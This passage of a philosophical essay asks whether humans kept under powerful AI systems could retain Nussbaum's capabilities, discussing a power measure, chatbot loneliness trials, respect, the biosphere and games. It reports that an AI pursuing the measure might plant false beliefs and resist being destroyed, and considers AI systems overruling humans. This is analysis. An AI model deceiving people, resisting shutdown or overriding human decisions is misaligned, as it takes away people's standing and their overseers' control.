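People may keep part of practical reason even when a stronger party can cancel their plans. Prisoners, for example, have formed deep convictions and thought hard about how to live. But because practical reason organises the other capabilities, someone who can't rely on keeping her home, work or neighbours has very little to plan with.

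### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to pursue human power as a goal. Their measure of that power is the most exact attempt so far in this discussion to determine how many plans a person could carry out. It starts with all the goals a person might have, because the AI neither knows nor guesses which ones she actually has. A goal here is a set of possible states of the world, such as all those in which she runs a bakery.

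For each goal, C is the chance that a person will reach it, given how people behave and what the AI will do, reduced for delay. C is 1 if she has already reached the goal and 0 if she never can. Otherwise, C is its expected value at the next step multiplied by γ, a number slightly below 1.

Her individual power, I, combines all her goals:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … )

C₁ is her chance of reaching the first goal, C₂ her chance of reaching the second, and so on. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than doubtful ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. The logarithm gives the result in bits, so each doubling of the number of goals she can reach for certain adds one bit.

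The power of everyone together, P, is:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … )

I₁ is the first person's power and I₂ the second's. The number ξ > 0 sets how much extra weight the measure gives to people who have little power. The AI would pursue a quantity L, which combines P over all future times. L has its own discount for delay and two more settings that penalise periods of low power and uncertain outcomes.

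Suppose Rosa is certain to reach whichever one of four goals she chooses: running a bakery, studying medicine, moving to the coast or keeping bees. Karim has only two such goals, keeping a vineyard or teaching. If ξ is 1 and we ignore delays, Rosa has 2 bits and Karim has 1, so P = −log₂ (¼ + ½) = 0.42.

| Situation | Rosa | Karim | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 goals, 2 bits | 2 goals, 1 bit | 0.42 |
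| Rosa gains four goals | 8 goals, 3 bits | 2 goals, 1 bit | 0.68 |
| Karim gains two goals | 4 goals, 2 bits | 4 goals, 2 bits | 1.00 |
| Rosa's power grows without limit | No limit | 2 goals, 1 bit | Approaches 1.00 |

Each of the two middle changes gives one person one extra bit, but helping Karim raises the measure more. Even unlimited power for Rosa would raise it no more than two new goals for Karim would. Reliability also matters. If Karim instead gained two goals with a 50% chance of reaching each, he would have 1.32 bits, less than the 1.58 he would have with one extra goal he was certain to reach.

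More options do not always mean more power on this measure, because people make mistakes. Someone who is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option has 0.70 bits of power with two options and 1.34 with eight, which is her maximum. With 100 options, she would pick the one she wants only about 8 percent of the time, and her power would fall below zero. An AI adviser that followed this measure would therefore show the sixteen-year-old a manageable list of careers rather than all of them at once.

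Because the measure counts goals people might have, they can't raise their score by wanting less. A contented person with only one reachable goal still has zero bits. This makes the measure much better suited to a preserved humanity than a satisfaction survey. But it treats all goals alike. Choosing among four careers counts the same as choosing among four flavours of ice cream, if each choice is equally reliable.

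The measure can also rise while people's judgement gets worse. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI pursuing it might give people false beliefs about one another if true ones would make them cooperate less well, and they suggest adding a penalty for doing so. In their model, the AI would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. They also expect their measure to miss some subtle but important aspects of power, which is one reason they would not have an AI maximise it fully.

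The measure doesn't capture whether people hold their options by right. If Karim can keep his vineyard only because AI systems allow it, and they are certain to go on allowing it, he scores the same as an owner. If there is a 1 percent chance that they will block each of his two goals, he loses just 0.03 bits. Binding promises can raise the score, but only because people plan better when they can predict what an AI will do. The AI systems could take the vineyard away and offer him an equally reliable chance to run a cheese shop. His score would stay the same, although they would have wronged him if the vineyard was his.

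## Affiliation and being treated as an equal

If AI systems swapped Karim's vineyard for a cheese shop, they would show him that they didn't need his consent. Such relations come under affiliation, which Nussbaum describes as "both personal and political." The personal half is living with other people and caring about them, and the political half is having the social bases of self-respect and being treated as an equal. AI systems could easily provide most of what people need to keep one another company, but they could not make anyone an equal by giving them things.

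### Time, places and permission to meet

People who no longer had to earn a living would have plenty of time for each other. Village halls, football pitches and trains to family weddings would use very little of a large AI economy's resources. Letting people gather requires no resources, but like free speech it depends on their standing, because AI systems could withdraw permission. They might allow choirs and birthday parties but forbid a meeting about who controls the power stations. That would fall short, since Nussbaum's definition of affiliation includes freedom of assembly and political speech as well as friendship.

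Company also requires other people who want it. A provider can't make such people, though it could make AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants.

### AI companions and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of chatbots and loneliness by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type to ChatGPT, to speak to a version with a neutral voice, or to speak to one with a more expressive voice. They also assigned each person to discuss a daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), a daily impersonal topic, or anything they liked.

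Over the month, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. The differences between groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who spoke to the chatbot finished about 0.03 or 0.04 points lower than people who typed, after adjusting for time spent. People given personal topics finished about 0.03 points higher than people who chose their own.

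People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more by the end of the trial. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led some of them to talk more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial can't show what years with a constant AI companion would do.

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing a brief daily journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction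 at around 9 percent. Chatting with Sam improved students' moods but reduced their loneliness no more than journaling did.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. It also cites evidence that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), over the course of a week, people felt less lonely on average after talking to a chatbot than just before. These results don't necessarily conflict with Li's, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely two weeks later.

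Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendly, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People still became more attached to the warm versions and were sadder to part from them. The conversations had no detectable benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

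Evidence over longer periods is weaker. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which largely accounted for their lower well-being. The study couldn't show which came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults for a year, reports some evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that chatbots then make them lonelier. The increase in loneliness appeared on a single question about emotional isolation but not on a broader measure of social connection.

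An AI companion could also make human company less satisfying by being too agreeable. In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal matters with an AI that either took their side or stayed neutral. Those whose AI took their side rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. When another 500 people tried three unlabelled styles of AI, 55 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A provider that gave people the companions they preferred might therefore make their time with friends slightly less satisfying.

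### Needing one another

AI help with everyday tasks may affect people's social lives too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Among those who answered a later survey, the two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI.

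The effect was small, and participants knew what the researchers had asked them to give up. But it suggests a problem that an AI provider would find hard to avoid. People often meet because they need something from one another. They form babysitting circles and volunteer fire brigades, or ask friends to help move a sofa. If AI systems did all this work, some friendships might never start. A preserved humanity could respond by keeping some jobs for itself, even if AI would do them better. A provider could also pair lonely people with each other, as Li did, instead of offering to be their friend.

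Even a companion that cured loneliness would not supply everything in this half of affiliation. Nussbaum's wording includes showing concern for "other human beings", so a person who talked only to machines would be missing part of it even if she was content. Li's explanation of her results gives a reason for this requirement other than prejudice in favour of humans. Sam expressed more empathy than the students did, but people had no chance to give it anything back, and she thinks that giving support makes people feel they matter. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that chatbots create no meaningful connection because "there's nothing there."

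Epley's claim may not hold for every future AI system. If one had interests, a person might be able to care for it, and Nussbaum's wording would then look too narrow. But an AI system that held much of the world's power would probably need very little from that person. A widower could do more for a neighbour whose husband has just died than for the AI system that provides for him.

People can therefore secure the personal half of affiliation with resources and practice, as long as other people nearby have some reason to see them. The exception is free assembly, which depends on standing.

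### Why respect cannot be for sale

Nussbaum usually holds that governments should offer people opportunities and let them refuse, but she makes an exception for respect. She imagines a government that gives everyone a penny and then charges a penny for respectful treatment. Everyone could afford respect, and anyone who kept the penny would have chosen to go without it. She rejects this scheme because her whole list of capabilities depends on dignity and respect. Making the penny easier to get would not help, because a government that charges for respect has already claimed the right to humiliate people who don't pay. Similarly, she thinks the law should forbid slavery even if most people favour it or the slave has signed a contract.

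AI systems would have little use for money, but they could make people give up other things to be treated as equals. Suppose they gave larger houses to people who accepted the legal status of a ward and agreed never to lodge a complaint. Most people might sign, and many might be pleased with the house. On Nussbaum's view, the AI systems still should not offer such a contract.

Politeness would also not be enough to make people equals, because AI systems could be polite to everyone with almost no effort while ignoring every objection to their decisions.

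Nussbaum lists the *social bases* of self-respect, which other people and institutions owe to a person. Some people keep their self-respect even in terrible conditions, as the Stoic philosopher Epictetus did when he was a slave, but his strength of character did not excuse the Romans who kept slaves. Few people have that strength, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that unjust institutions can do devastating damage to self-respect.

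### Respect and esteem

AI systems that were better than humans at everything could still regard them as equals, if equality rests on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect. This means giving proper weight, when deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person. Darwall distinguishes it from appraisal respect, which is a good opinion of someone's character or of how well they do something, such as play the cello. People can deserve very different amounts of appraisal respect while all being owed the same recognition respect, just as a terrible driver has the same right to a fair trial as a racing champion.

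An AI system could have a low opinion of human mathematics without insulting anyone. But demolishing a mathematician's house without hearing her objection would insult her, even if the system admired her proofs.

Being treated as an equal requires more than having one's presence taken into account. A careful hiker takes account of a cliff, and an AI system might be careful around humans in the same way because they could damage its equipment. *What's a Woman Worth?* describes the corresponding kind of self-respect as valuing oneself as everyone's moral equal, with a legitimate claim to respectful treatment, and being unwilling to accept less. People under AI predominance could value themselves this way, but they might have no means of refusing lesser treatment.

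Mordacci's *A Short History and Theory of Respect* instead divides respect into hierarchical and egalitarian kinds. He argues that respect for superiors is the more basic idea and that the Enlightenment, particularly Kant, did most to establish respect among equals. If he is right, it would be risky to assume that any intelligent being will come to respect others as equals, because humans took a very long time to do so.

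### Whether respect among humans is enough

Perhaps people don't need AI systems to treat them as equals, as long as they treat each other that way. The philosopher John Rawls provides much of the case for this view. He thought people need to feel that their plans are worth carrying out, and that they get this feeling largely from associations whose members value what they do, such as a congregation or a sports club. He also thought people mostly compare themselves with others in a similar position, so a society with many associations divides into "noncomparing groups", and the inequalities between them hurt less. For example, the members of a village choir can be proud of their Christmas concert without comparing themselves with the Berlin Philharmonic.

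Humanity as a whole could be a noncomparing group. Sprinters don't feel humiliated that cheetahs are faster. Religious believers have kept their self-respect under a God they consider infinitely greater, and monks who obey the same abbot can treat one another as equals. Every kind of discrimination that Nussbaum's text forbids, such as by race, sex or caste, is one that humans practise on each other. A preserved humanity could abolish them all and might be far more equal than any society today.

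But associations supply only part of what Rawls thought self-respect requires. *Three kinds of self-respect in Rawls* distinguishes a person's confidence in her own values from her recognition that she has a certain status as a person, and links these to the different roles of communities of interest and basic institutions. Rawls relied on equal citizenship to provide that status. The worst singer in the village choir can vote and sue on the same terms as the conductor of the Philharmonic, so she can ignore the difference in their talents. His noncomparing groups soften inequalities among people who are already equal citizens. In the American South under segregation, Black churches and colleges gave many people confidence and pride, but the law still treated them as inferiors.

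The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the main reason to include the rulers in the comparison. She thinks equality is a relation in which people owe one another a justification for how they treat each other, and nobody has to grovel to be heard. Having the same amount of something isn't enough. She particularly objects to welfare that people can claim only by presenting themselves as pitiful or inferior. Emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019) explains her distinction between hierarchies of command, standing and esteem, which the table applies to AI predominance.

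| Hierarchy | What the people at the bottom lack | Under AI predominance |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Freedom from orders they had no part in making | Present wherever AI systems overrule humans |
| Standing | Equal weight for their interests and claims | Depends on whether AI systems have to answer human claims |
| Esteem | Honour and admiration | Avoidable, because humans can admire one another |

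Noncomparing groups mainly help with esteem. They do nothing about command, and they can't make AI systems answer anyone's claim. Humphries (2021), in *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect*, argues that concern for people as agents supports the republican aim of not leaving them vulnerable to others' power. Such vulnerability doesn't seem to rule out respect in every case, since parents can respect a child who is entirely in their power, although they are supposed to be preparing the child to leave. If it always did, no degree of kindness could make AI predominance respectful.

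Control by AI systems can insult people even if the systems are equipment, like a dam, and have no opinion of anyone. Suppose a government builds a machine to enforce its caste laws and then dies out. The machine still turns people away from the temple because of their caste, and those people are victims of a ranking that its builders made. So defenders of respect among humans can't always answer by returning to the objection that nobody looks down on the humans AI systems control.

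If nobody intended to rank humans below anything, and the AI systems that control the world really are equipment, then humans could meet Nussbaum's requirement of equal worth among themselves. If AI systems can instead form their own ends and make claims, as *Artificial Persons* suggests they might, they would be among the "others" whose worth humans are supposed to equal. They could not treat humans as equals while demanding answers from them and owing none in return. Whether a preserved humanity has this capability may therefore depend partly on the unsettled question of whether AI systems can form ends and make claims.

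### Equal worth without equal powers

Anderson's account is awkward for people who can't easily justify themselves to others or follow a justification. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* asks what it offers people with terminal conditions or mental disabilities, and suggests conceding that the reasons to care for them are humanitarian and have nothing to do with equality. That answer should worry a preserved humanity, because AI systems could say the same about all humans, who might seem too slow to consult but still deserving of kindness.

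Nussbaum gives disabled people a stronger claim. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she criticises the social contract tradition for assuming that the people who choose society's principles are the same people the principles are meant to serve. The choosers in these theories are roughly equal in power and cooperate for mutual advantage, so people with severe disabilities are at best an afterthought. Nussbaum starts from equal dignity instead, and wants people with cognitive disabilities to have the same capabilities as everyone else, with extra help for those who need it. A surrogate may exercise some of these capabilities for them, for example by voting on behalf of someone who can't make the choice.

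If a woman with Down syndrome has the same worth as a physicist, then a difference in intelligence doesn't by itself create a difference in worth, and it is hard to see why a larger difference would. Dependence doesn't reduce anyone's worth either, and people can have claims of justice even if they have nothing to trade. These conclusions would matter to humans whose work earned less than the cost of their food.

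The analogy weakens because AI systems are a different kind of being from humans. Nussbaum reserves equal political entitlements for children of human parents, and says other animals have a dignity appropriate to their own species. AI systems could take the same view of humans, and might conclude that human dignity calls for good housing, medicine and company, but not for a vote on anything important. Most people who care about animals think of them in roughly this way. To claim more, humans would have to argue that any being that can form a plan of life and demand reasons is entitled to equal standing. That argument would also support equal standing for AI systems with the same abilities.

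Humans have motives for protecting disabled people that AI systems would lack. Every adult was once a dependent infant and could be disabled by a stroke tomorrow, and disabled people have parents and siblings who vote. An AI system has never been human and won't become one. It might expect stronger AI systems to replace it, and so want a custom of treating weaker parties as equals, but that motive is much less reliable than a parent's concern for a disabled child.

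It also matters who made the rules. The court cases that opened American public schools to disabled children subjected the schools' decisions to outside review, and a court can remove a guardian who neglects a ward. Under AI predominance, the AI guardian would also control the legislature and the courts. Good treatment would then show that the guardian was kind, but not that its wards had any standing to demand it.

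Surrogates would be especially open to abuse. Nussbaum allows a surrogate to supply part of a capability when someone can't develop enough ability to choose for herself. "Enough" should mean enough to run one's own life, which most adults can do even if an AI system could do it better. If the standard were instead a far more intelligent AI system, every human might seem to need a surrogate, and AI systems could offer to cast everyone's vote. Nussbaum introduces surrogates to include people who would otherwise have no vote, but using them this way would take votes from adults who can cast their own.

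## Living with other species, and play

The eighth capability on Nussbaum's list is being able to care about animals, plants and "the world of nature", and to live in relation to them. A relationship requires something real, such as a dog that comes when its owner calls or a pear tree that fruits badly after a late frost. People can also care about things that are far away, as a woman in Nairobi can care about whales she will never see, but those things must exist and be able to do well or badly.

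AI systems could give everyone a dog and a garden very cheaply. They could also give everyone a room that simulates a rainforest, including its smells. Whether this would be enough depends on how much of "the world of nature" people need, which Nussbaum's list doesn't specify.

### Gardens, simulations and living ecosystems

A simulated forest contains nothing whose welfare a visitor could be concerned about, unless it includes creatures that can suffer, which would raise problems of its own. If a visitor snaps a branch, no tree is worse off. If the forest is beautiful, it belongs with works of art under item 4.

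A garden is real, but it depends on habitats elsewhere. The swallows that nest in an English barn spend the winter in southern Africa and need insects at both ends of the journey. Large animals need far more room than a garden. According to a letter to The New York Review of Books, written in reply to an essay by Nussbaum, most vertebrate species need large areas of basically untouched environment, and several prominent biologists want to keep 30 to 50 percent of the planet free of human interference. On land alone, the lower figure is about 45 million square kilometres, one and a half times the area of Africa. The sealed city the size of France would be too small, however good its parks were.

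AI systems also couldn't delay providing ecosystems the way they could delay building hospitals. An oak wood takes centuries to grow, and an extinct species may be impossible to bring back. AI systems would have to secure this capability mainly by leaving existing ecosystems alone from the start.

But hundreds of millions of people already live in large cities with little contact with other species beyond pets, potted plants and city birds, and it would be insulting to tell them that their lives lack dignity. Nussbaum requires an ample amount of each capability, not the most possible, and she doesn't mention wilderness in describing this one. One could also argue that if forests matter to people mainly because they are calming, a good enough copy would be enough.

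A person with a cat and a garden does have a relation with other species. But the city dweller can also take a train to the coast, and she could visit the forests she sees on television, give money to protect them, or vote for a party that would. People who had only gardens would have lost those options, even if most would never have used them. So the item requires living ecosystems as well as gardens, though it is hard to say how much land would meet the threshold.

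### Enjoying nature and being responsible for it

The letter responded to an essay that The New York Review of Books adapted from Nussbaum's book *Justice for Animals* (2023). In the essay, she criticises the Romantic love of wild nature. She argues that the Romantic walker goes to the mountains to feel renewed, so his love of them is mostly about himself and has little to do with what he owes the animals there. She grants that this love of nature has done some good, because people preserved places where they could have that experience. She also saw an ugly version of it in Botswana, where tourists left camp at four in the morning and watched avidly as rare wild dogs tore an antelope apart.

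She thinks there is no longer any wild nature to leave alone. Governments keep poachers out of African refuges and spray the refuges for tsetse flies, and everywhere humans decide which habitats animals may keep. In her view, people can only choose what kind of stewardship to practice and how much. She visited a bird sanctuary outside Wellington, New Zealand, with netting too high for a cat or rabbit to get over. The netting has only three sides, so the birds can leave. She says they are free precisely because people control the space.

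The philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka take a different view in *Zoopolis* (2011). They treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens, since humans bred them to live in human society. Foxes, pigeons and other animals that live among people without belonging to anyone are residents but not citizens. Wild animals are more like foreign nations, with a right to their own territory and way of life. Humans may help them, for example after a disaster, but shouldn't run their lives.

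Nussbaum's view requires much more intervention. According to Asterisk's *The Virtue of Wonder*, it implies that letting a wild animal die of a treatable illness is, in principle, as unjust as letting a child die of one. Protecting every antelope and hammerhead shark would take massive and costly interference. Newbrook, in *Justice, Environment and Virtue in Martha Nussbaum’s Capabilities Approach*, calls this "policing nature" and says it conflicts with what many environmentalists believe. The letter writer objects that the species in her examples needed rescuing only because people had put them at risk.

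Nussbaum would mostly leave predators alone for now, because people know too little to interfere safely. AI systems might find a way to feed every lion on cultured meat and keep the antelope from overrunning the grassland. That would remove her main reason for holding back, but Donaldson and Kymlicka's reason would remain.

On both views, people should do something for animals, which is different from enjoying them. The tourist in Botswana needs only a jeep and a reserve with animals in it, and AI systems could supply both. The warden who sprays for flies has a different relation to the place, because the animals' lives depend partly on her decisions. People can be responsible for animals on a small scale by keeping a dog or restoring a pond, provided nobody takes the job away from them, but they would need political power to be responsible for a whole ocean.

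Nussbaum's wording does not clearly require this larger responsibility. A child can sincerely worry about polar bears without being able to help them. But concern that can never lead to action probably fades, much as anger does when nobody ever answers it. The test should therefore give one verdict on contact with nature and small-scale care, which need resources and some practice, and another on control over the biosphere, which depends on standing and counts under political control.

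### Who decides what happens to the biosphere

| Arrangement | Who decides about land, seas and wildlife | What people can do for other species |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary care | AI systems | Keep pets and gardens, visit reserves, make requests |
| Guaranteed endowment | AI systems, except on land that people own | Buy land and run it as a reserve |
| Separate self-government | Humans within their territory, AI systems elsewhere | Pass conservation laws for the territory |
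| Shared government | Humans and AI systems together | Win or lose votes about the whole planet |

A family with a guaranteed endowment could own a marsh and look after it for generations, but the marsh would dry out if AI systems diverted the river upstream. A self-governing human territory would have the same problem on a larger scale, since air, seas and migrating birds cross its border. It could ban shooting swallows and still lose them if AI systems built over the land where they spend the winter. Humans would have a say about the whole biosphere only under shared government.

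Having a say wouldn't guarantee good decisions. Humans might vote to drain the marsh themselves, and their record so far is poor. AI systems under discretionary care could easily be better for wildlife than people have ever been, and animals would have reason to welcome that, but people would lose their own part in it. They might also face a conflict with item 3, because a larger human population needs land that other species use. OpenGlobalRights' *The right to strive in a changing world*, a review of *Justice for Animals*, complains that Nussbaum seems to think educating women is enough to deal with this.

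AI predominance would also put people in the position animals are in now. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Listening to the Nonhuman World* quotes the book's first page: "No non-human animal escapes human domination." Wild horses in the United States, Nussbaum writes, can roam only because human law allows it. People in a human territory could likewise be free only because AI law allowed it. If good stewardship is the best that animals can hope for, AI systems might conclude that the same is true for humans, and run the territory like the sanctuary outside Wellington.

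Nussbaum counts respect for animals' chosen way of life as a reason against interfering with them, and a human population can state its choice far more clearly than other animals can. She does compare care for animals with public health insurance, which few people condemn as paternalism, but voters can remove a government whose insurance they dislike. Donaldson and Kymlicka give humans a firmer claim, since on their view a community keeps its territory even if someone else would manage it better.

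### The Sun as material

People who expect superintelligent AI have also argued about whether it would take the Sun apart, and whether it should. Those who think it would point out that building computers takes matter and energy, and that the Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light-years of Earth. Competing AI systems would each try to get the Sun before a rival did, while a single AI system in control would use the extra computing power to make discoveries sooner. One advocate of this view expects it to happen within 10,000 years. A sceptic answers that pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as it now puts out in 20 million years, so the work might go much more slowly.

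The argument over whether to dismantle the Sun is mainly about people's attachment to it. One side says that most people would want to go on living on Earth, in their bodies and under the real Sun, and would never vote to dismantle it. The other side replies that an artificial sun could give Earth the same light with less than a billionth of the real one's output. By a rough estimate, waiting even two years before spreading outward would put about 200 galaxies permanently out of reach. This side asks whether it is worth giving up 80 trillion stars so that a few traditional communities can have the original Sun instead of a perfect replica. Others propose compromises, such as building industry from a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which would change nothing on Earth, or starting with another star.

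A replica sun, unlike a simulated forest, would preserve most of item 8, because real wheat would grow under it and real larks would sing at dawn. Someone who cared about the Sun itself would lose something, as a widow would if a thief swapped her wedding ring for an exact copy. But item 8 is mainly about living things, so that loss alone probably wouldn't put the person below the threshold.

Who makes the decision matters more. When one participant said that a majority would never agree, another answered that the public has opposed many useful things, such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that an uninformed majority shouldn't be able to stop a project whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. AI systems could make the same argument against any human attachment that took a lot of resources to accommodate, including the attachment to forests.

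### What play requires

Item 9 on Nussbaum's list requires that people be able to laugh, play and enjoy recreation. She regards play as part of what makes a life worthwhile, not merely as useful for health or work. AI systems that did the housework would free up time for the women she describes, who come home from a job and then have to do it themselves. A preserved humanity could be much better off than people are today, at least in leisure time.

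The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known reason to think that superior machines would not spoil games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." His fuller definition has four parts. A player aims at a result that can be described without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. She uses only the means that the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand. She accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

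A golfer could always have walked to the hole and dropped the ball in. A robot that sinks every shot is another efficient way to get it there, and she has as much reason to decline the robot as to decline carrying the ball. Likewise, a chess player who secretly takes moves from a computer gets the winning position without having played for it.

Under Suits's definition, a provider could also ruin play. It could make recreation compulsory, so that the attempt was no longer voluntary, or remove the obstacle by secretly letting everyone win, as parents do with small children. The definition doesn't cover play without rules, such as a child splashing in a puddle, but machines threaten that kind of play even less than they threaten games like golf.

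Whether people would still want to play is an open question. They might give up chess once the best player in the world was a machine, or they might lose the friends they played with. We can already check the first possibility in chess and Go, where machines now beat the best human players.

### Chess after superhuman machines

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat any human. Meanwhile, the website Chess.com grew from one million members in 2010 to 10 million in 2014, according to its page *Chess Stats*. It passed 100 million in December 2022 and 250 million a little over three years later, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026).

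Membership overstates the number of players, because people abandon accounts or open several. The company's *The Board Report* (2026) gives an average of 9.7 million active users a day in the first quarter of 2026, less than 4 percent of the membership but 17.7 percent more than a year earlier. It also gives a total of 2.6 billion games for the quarter, or about 29 million a day, but doesn't specify whether this includes games against bots. According to *State of Chess* (2026), which counts games against bots separately, people played 23,035,551 games against other people on the site on 17 February 2026.

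All these figures come from a company that wants to look popular, and some of the growth must be people who used to play in person moving online. The figures can't show that engines made chess more popular, since a Netflix documentary may have done more, but they are strong evidence that an unbeatable machine doesn't put people off playing. According to The Decoder, Kasparov himself says that AI hasn't hurt chess and that people still follow human players.

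### Go and the retirement of Lee Sedol

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in 2019 after 25 years as a professional. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he could no longer enjoy playing. He said that people used to be in awe of originality, and that much of that awe had vanished since AI appeared. In another interview with the newspaper, he said that he had learned Go as a scholar and an artist would, and that AI made him doubt whether it was really so valuable. He also said that he wouldn't turn professional if he had his life again.

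This is a serious loss, and Suits's definition doesn't remove it. But Lee could still play after 2016. He also seems to have wanted to find moves nobody had found and to be the person others learned from, and a machine can take both away without changing the rules. An amateur who plays her brother on Sundays doesn't face this loss, because she never had either. Lee has since become more hopeful. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* quotes him as saying, "The human game can continue," and at an event in March 2026 he said that human moves contain personality and emotion, which AI lacks.

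There is good evidence about what happened to the players who stayed. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after his own move and after the move the program ranked highest. If his move left him with a 52 percent chance and the program's would have left him with 55 percent, his move scored 97 out of 100.

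Scores were nearly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also began making novel moves earlier in the game. A game's novel move is the first one that makes its sequence different from every earlier game in the researchers' records. Before AI, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on average than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap almost closed. The differences per move are small, but each player makes 30 moves in the part of the game the researchers studied.

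Memorising the program's moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but it can't explain all of it. Shin and colleagues found that the improvement remained when they removed the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched the program's choice. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Replies improved even just after an opponent had departed from the program's line. The study can't prove that AI caused the change, though the timing makes it likely. And since an AI program scored the moves, "better" here means better by the standard of a program much like the ones the professionals were learning from.

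That limit matters to the dispute about originality. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* says that professionals now copy AI moves where they once developed their own style, and that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, matches the program's choice more than 37 percent of the time. That number doesn't show much, since professionals as a group matched the program's choice about as often in the 2023 study, which goes back to 1950. A style could still disappear while the moves got stronger. A comment on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* complains instead that engines are too strong and too silent to be good partners for playing a game or discussing it afterwards. On this view, the danger to Go is that players study alone with a program when they used to study with each other.

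In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games of Go against the AI KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that he resigned the first game after his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99 percent. He won the second by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in that game he followed a standard opening for more than 50 moves without a mistake, then cut KataGo's largest group in two. He won the third by 11.5 points.

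He had said beforehand that nobody could beat AI in an even game. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he adds that he couldn't promise to keep winning with two stones, and the newspaper reports that some analysts had thought he might even need six. The handicap worked as Suits would expect. The organisers changed the obstacle until the result was in doubt, which gave people a contest to watch again, and they can add a stone if KataGo improves.

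### A life of games

In *The Grasshopper*, Suits imagines a utopia in which machines meet every need, and argues that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. A man who longed to build a house could still build one, but carpentry would be a game for him because he could have a finished house just by asking.

The philosopher John Danaher develops this idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks people's actions will have less and less effect on the world as machines take over curing diseases and making discoveries. He regards merging with technology to keep up as risky and likely to preserve some of the worst features of working life. He prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, which needn't involve computers, where people pursue activities with no very important stakes, mainly games. He argues that much of the value of difficult work comes from doing it, and that games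 keep this value. A climber, for example, learns skill and patience, befriends climbing partners, and can treat them well or badly.

This is a better case than it may sound. The summit is of no use to the climber, but reaching it is an achievement because it is hard and she did it herself.

Yet a surgeon who saves a child has done something that the winner of a surgery game hasn't, even if both showed the same skill, because without the surgeon the child might have died. Suits recognizes this problem at the end of *The Grasshopper*, where he imagines his utopians deciding that a life of nothing but games is scarcely worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those built by machines, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again.

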